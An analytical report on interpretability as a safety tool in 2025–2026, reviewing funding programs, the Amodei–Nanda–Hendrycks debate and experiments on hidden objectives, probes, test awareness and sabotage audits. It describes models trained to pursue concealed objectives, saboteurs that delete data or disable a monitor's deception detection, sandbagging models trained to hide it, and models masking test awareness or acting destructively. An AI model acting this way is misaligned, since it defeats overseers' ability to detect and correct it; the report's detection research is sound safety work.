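|---|---|---|
| DARPA's XAI | Why a system gave an answer | Someone deciding whether to rely on it |
| DARPA's CLARA | Which facts and rules led to a conclusion | An expert in the subject |
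| AI Forge | What makes a system fail, and when it will | The people operating it |
| IARPA's TrojAI | Whether someone planted a trigger in a model | A buyer or inspector |
| AISI's lie-detection research | Whether a model is lying | A safety tester |
| Bengio's Canadian grant | What hidden reasons may lie behind a statement | A monitor for AI agents |

ARIA requires the model of the world around the network to be readable. It doesn't require an explanation of the network itself, so it is not in the table.

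The biggest difference is still between explaining a system to its users, the goal of XAI, and detecting hidden behavior, the goal of TrojAI. An explanation has to be short and relevant to the user's decision, while a detector needn't explain much but has to work even if the system has learned to conceal something. An agency could fund excellent research on one and get almost nothing it could use for the other.

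An AI agent that orders medicines for a hospital could need both. With a system like CLARA's, a pharmacist might see that the agent ordered insulin because the stock had fallen below 50 vials and a rule required it to reorder. ARIA's method might prove that the hospital won't run out as long as demand stays within the range in the world model. Neither would reveal that the agent was lying when it reported finding no cheaper supplier. A lie detector might, but it couldn't show the pharmacist whether 50 vials was a sensible limit.

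## How interpretability has performed as a safety tool, 2025 to 2026

The programs that fund interpretability want different things explained, but they all assume that better explanations will make advanced AI safer. Most of the evidence on this comes from AI companies, which can examine the internals of their own models. Since 2025, Anthropic researchers have used interpretability to trace a real fault in a model before its release. But finding nothing wrong in a model's internals is not yet enough to conclude that the model is safe.

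### The dispute of 2025

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for urgency in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He argued that developers can't rule out deception or power-seeking in a model whose workings they don't understand. Questioning the model is unreliable because a deceptive model would hide its deception. Researchers had recently found more than 30 million features in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They could also trace some chains of reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated features for Dallas, then Texas, then Austin.

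Amodei expected interpretability methods to become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so he argued that the research had to speed up. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027.

The forecast is the weakest step. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so 30 million would be only 3% of them. Even a complete list wouldn't tell researchers whether the model was deceptive, and he acknowledged this gap between theory and practical value. He wanted governments to limit chip exports to China, which would allow more time for the research, and to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He didn't ask governments for research grants in the essay.

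Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, soon published a reply, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He accepted that a deceptive model can tell testers whatever they want to hear and that faking its internal calculations seems harder, but argued that this doesn't mean researchers can read those calculations reliably. Their tools miss things, and they have no known correct answers to check their readings against. To rule out deception, they would have to show that no part of the model produces it, including a "long tail" of odd rules for special cases. A capable model might also learn to disguise its internals.

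Nanda therefore recommended combining several imperfect methods that make different mistakes. For example, a probe that uses little compute could screen a million conversations and flag 2% of them, leaving 20,000 for a slower, more accurate AI reviewer to read. Nanda was also more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't.

One commenter suggested a way around the difficulty of proving that a model contains no deception. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Another commenter replied that existing explanations cover only tiny parts of models and account for perhaps 20% to 50% of those parts. Nanda added that researchers might wrongly think they understood a part that still contained something harmful. The idea may become useful, but it can't support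 a safety claim now.

A more practical comment was that companies work hard to make commercial models sound friendly. A model's words may therefore be less trustworthy in a product than in an academic experiment, which would make its internals relatively more valuable. This is a good reason to include interpretability among the safety methods, as Nanda also wanted.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott were more critical. In their essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they objected to trying to explain models neuron by neuron. They argued that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so short an explanation could capture the model's behavior, developers wouldn't need such a large model. A short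 explanation also has to leave out rare cases, where, they wrote, much of the danger lies.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also thought the method's record was poor. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a classifier's answer, hardly changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. DeepMind spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that performed one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred to study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than individual molecules.

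Their compression argument is strong against explaining a whole model, but an inspector may have a much narrower yes-or-no question, such as whether the model is lying in a particular message. A detector can be right about that without summarizing terabytes of weights. The alternative they recommend also reads and changes activations, so a government that accepted their whole argument would still have reason to fund interpretability, though less reason to fund mechanistic work.

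### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective. Its researchers first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. The study had supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models shared, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases while concealing the reason, which was that its objective was to do whatever it believed would earn a high score.

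Four teams of people investigated the model (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Three found the objective, according to the United Nations University, which credits sparse autoencoders with helping the teams connect the model's odd behavior to the documents. Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyze data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 42% of the time (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*).

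Later work made the autoencoders' contribution look less impressive. Agents succeeded when the autoencoder had been trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed when those documents were left out of the autoencoder's data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) raises the concern that the autoencoder had mostly served as a complicated way to search the training data. An auditor could take a feature active when the model added chocolate, look up the texts that activated it most strongly, and find the fake study among them. A plain text search might have found it too. Neither method would work if a model had learned its objective from thousands of small rewards, with no document describing it.

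### DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders were better than existing tools at detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on the open model Gemma 2 9B's activations for 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of unfamiliar kinds. Some contained new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Others looked dangerous but were harmless, such as a request for synonyms of the main words in a threatening text.

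An ordinary linear probe did better on unfamiliar prompts than the classifiers built on autoencoder features, with an AUC of 0.999. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a classifier built on a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidents of the training data. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training prompts. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

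The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped the researchers improve the data. One autoencoder feature separated the two classes well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this difference before the comparison. Otherwise the linear probe might have learned it and failed on new prompts. Smith and colleagues didn't think their result was decisive by itself, but other groups had reported similar failures, and in March 2025 the team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

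Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this result as evidence against mechanistic interpretability. It is good evidence against relying on sparse autoencoders. But the linear probe also reads the model's internals, so a funder who wants an inexpensive monitor should find the result encouraging. The probe reveals little about how the model recognizes harm. Nanda later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes".

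### Reading Opus 4.6 before its release

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features that a researcher still has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic wanted explanations in ordinary sentences, so they jointly trained two copies of the model they were studying. The first copy receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the vector.

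The researchers measured accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average vector)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. After preparatory training on summaries, the systems typically started at 0.3 to 0.4 and ended at 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used these natural language autoencoders while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the prompt included the word "vodka" and the model answered in Russian. The word did not seem to be the cause, because the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The researchers suspected that someone had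 translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language, and they found examples of this when they searched the data.

This is a good way to use interpretability. The descriptions suggested a cause, and the researchers confirmed it in the training data, so they didn't have to trust the descriptions. However, the fault was more embarrassing than dangerous, and the model hadn't tried to hide it.

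The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. AISI had been unable to determine whether later Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 or were just better at recognizing tests. For each response, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 words or word fragments at random and generated a description of the model's activations at each. They counted the response as test-aware if any description indicated that the model suspected a test.

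Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while coding. In 16% of cases, descriptions of the model's internal activations indicated that it was aware of being tested, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations on the company's website.

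These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. With 50 descriptions per response, a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each would produce at least one in about 5% of responses. The low figure for real conversations suggests false alarms are rarer than that. The method also missed cases. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the model openly mentioned its suspicions more often than the descriptions revealed them, apparently because sampling random positions can miss a short remark in a long answer.

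Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every test, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A developer could use such a comparison to choose the more convincing version of a test, but not to show that a model had no suspicions.

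### The auditing game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the auditing game in a harder form. An AI agent had to find the hidden objective without access to the data that instilled it, and the researchers trained the interpretability tools on general text that did not include the fake study. The agent succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

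In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the chocolate to the model's other habits.

Despite the improvement, the agent still failed in at least 85% of runs. At a success rate of 13%, ten independent runs would include at least one correct report about 75% of the time. But most of the reports would be wrong, and investigators of a real model would have no known answer to check them against. They would also have to choose the right layer to read. The descriptions mentioned reward models when the researchers read a layer near the middle of the network, but not when they read one two-thirds of the way through.

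Interpretability was also sometimes less useful than searching the training data. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the fake study almost immediately, and the autoencoders added nothing.

### An audit that used only behavior

Anthropic's most successful blind audit of 2026 did not examine the models' internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to judge the models. The auditor classified all five correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur.

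The agent's own reports identified only one of the three. It had noticed incriminating behavior by the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores hid the evidence. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts each score nine points higher for misconduct, the average rises by less than a tenth of a point. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In one, a saboteur that was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor had changed it so that it could no longer detect deception.

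These saboteurs had no training in concealment. The red team in AISI's sandbagging contest did train its models to hide what they were doing, and AISI's auditors were right about only two models out of five. The two experiments differed in many other ways, but they suggest that reading transcripts works well on saboteurs that haven't been trained to hide their behavior and much less well on those that have. Interpretability could add the most in the second case, but its results there are still weak.

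### Which 2025 conclusions changed

Anthropic's researchers have used interpretability to trace a real fault in a leading model, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's 2025 claim that its returns had been "roughly nonexistent" is no longer true. Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about explaining every part of a network have held up better. Natural language autoencoders describe whole activation vectors rather than individual neurons or circuits, which is closer to the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended. DeepMind's decision to do less work on sparse autoencoders also looks sound.

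Nanda became more pessimistic about complete explanations during 2025. Introducing their interview, Robert Wiblin wrote that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the DeepMind team's move to problems on which it could measure success with today's models. One inspiration was Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering had been more effective than complex methods. The 2026 results mostly support this change, since the most useful explanations were those researchers could check by other means.

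Amodei's goal for 2027 looks much too ambitious. A method that finds a planted objective in 15% of attempts is far from detecting most problems reliably, and Anthropic's own risk assessments have relied on other evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Mythos 5, the technical report released with the model, that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for its users. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. This was useful to know about a model that tried to attack a real software project in AISI's test a month later, but it didn't let anyone predict when the model would do so.

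In its September 2026 system card for two later models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The change came from these incidents rather than from anything its researchers found in a model's internals.

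### What public money can add

The most valuable contribution may be better ways to measure whether an explanation is true, because an explanation can be false even when it allows accurate reconstruction. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoders, reconstruction improved but the rate of false claims about the text stayed about the same. One description of a rhyme about a rabbit quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the text. Readers can catch that mistake by checking the original, but they can't check a claim about what the model suspects in the same way.

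The researchers found some partial checks on the descriptions. A claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighboring words is more likely to be true. They could also test a claim by changing it. In the rhyme, the descriptions indicated that the model was planning to end a line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. A success is evidence that the model was using the plan, but a failure could mean that the description was wrong or the change was too crude.

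Public funders could pay for a common set of such tests, with planted facts, misleading alternatives and rules for counting failures. Companies have less reason to fund one, since it might show that a competitor's tool is better. AI Forge asked for continuous checks on explanations in its first list of challenges, so there is already some official interest.

Independent researchers could also repeat the companies' experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the grading rules for the auditing game after finding that the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. They adjusted the new rules to match their own judgments of 22 reports and used an Anthropic model to grade the results. The change was reasonable, but the same team had built the tool, written the rules and supervised the grading. A publicly funded group could test whether the tool keeps its advantage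 under rules written by someone else.

Some of the materials for this work are already public. Sheshadri and colleagues released an open copy of the model from the auditing game, and Anthropic released its code and trained autoencoders for several open models. Computing costs are a bigger obstacle than access to materials. The method generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every position it reads. At 300 per position, a transcript of 10,000 positions would require three million. Shared computing like that provided by NSF through NDIF could let academics run studies they couldn't otherwise afford.

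### Access to the strongest models

Grants and computing time don't give researchers access to a company's best models. A natural language autoencoder starts as two copies of the model it explains, so building one for Opus 4.6 requires its weights. A university can test the method on open models, but it can't check whether Anthropic interpreted Opus 4.6 correctly.

Without that access, outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with reports from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, and did not evaluate the models. Amodei's proposed disclosure rules would give such reviewers more to read, but the reviewers would still be judging a company's account of its own tests.

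Amodei has a fair point that many interpretability problems don't require enormous computing resources and suit academic researchers. A doctoral student can develop a better probe on a small open model, but that doesn't show that the probe works on a commercial model that has had much more training in how to present itself. The student's work also doesn't help when a government needs to know about a particular model that a company is about to release.

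Companies have legitimate reasons to refuse outsiders access to their models. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, and a thief could remove a model's safety training. Detailed access to activations might also reveal commercial secrets or help someone train a model to evade the detectors. These are stronger arguments against handing over the weights than against letting outsiders run experiments. NDIF already lets outside researchers run experiments on open models.

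A company could offer the same service for a closed model to a few approved groups, with limits on how much data they could take away. Anthropic already allows some external testing, and reported in its September system card that the nonprofit METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment of how much its models were speeding up AI research. For interpretability, outside groups would need to be free to choose which activations to read and to publish unwelcome results. Public funders could ask for those terms when companies join programs such as the Alignment Project and AI Forge, as several companies already have.
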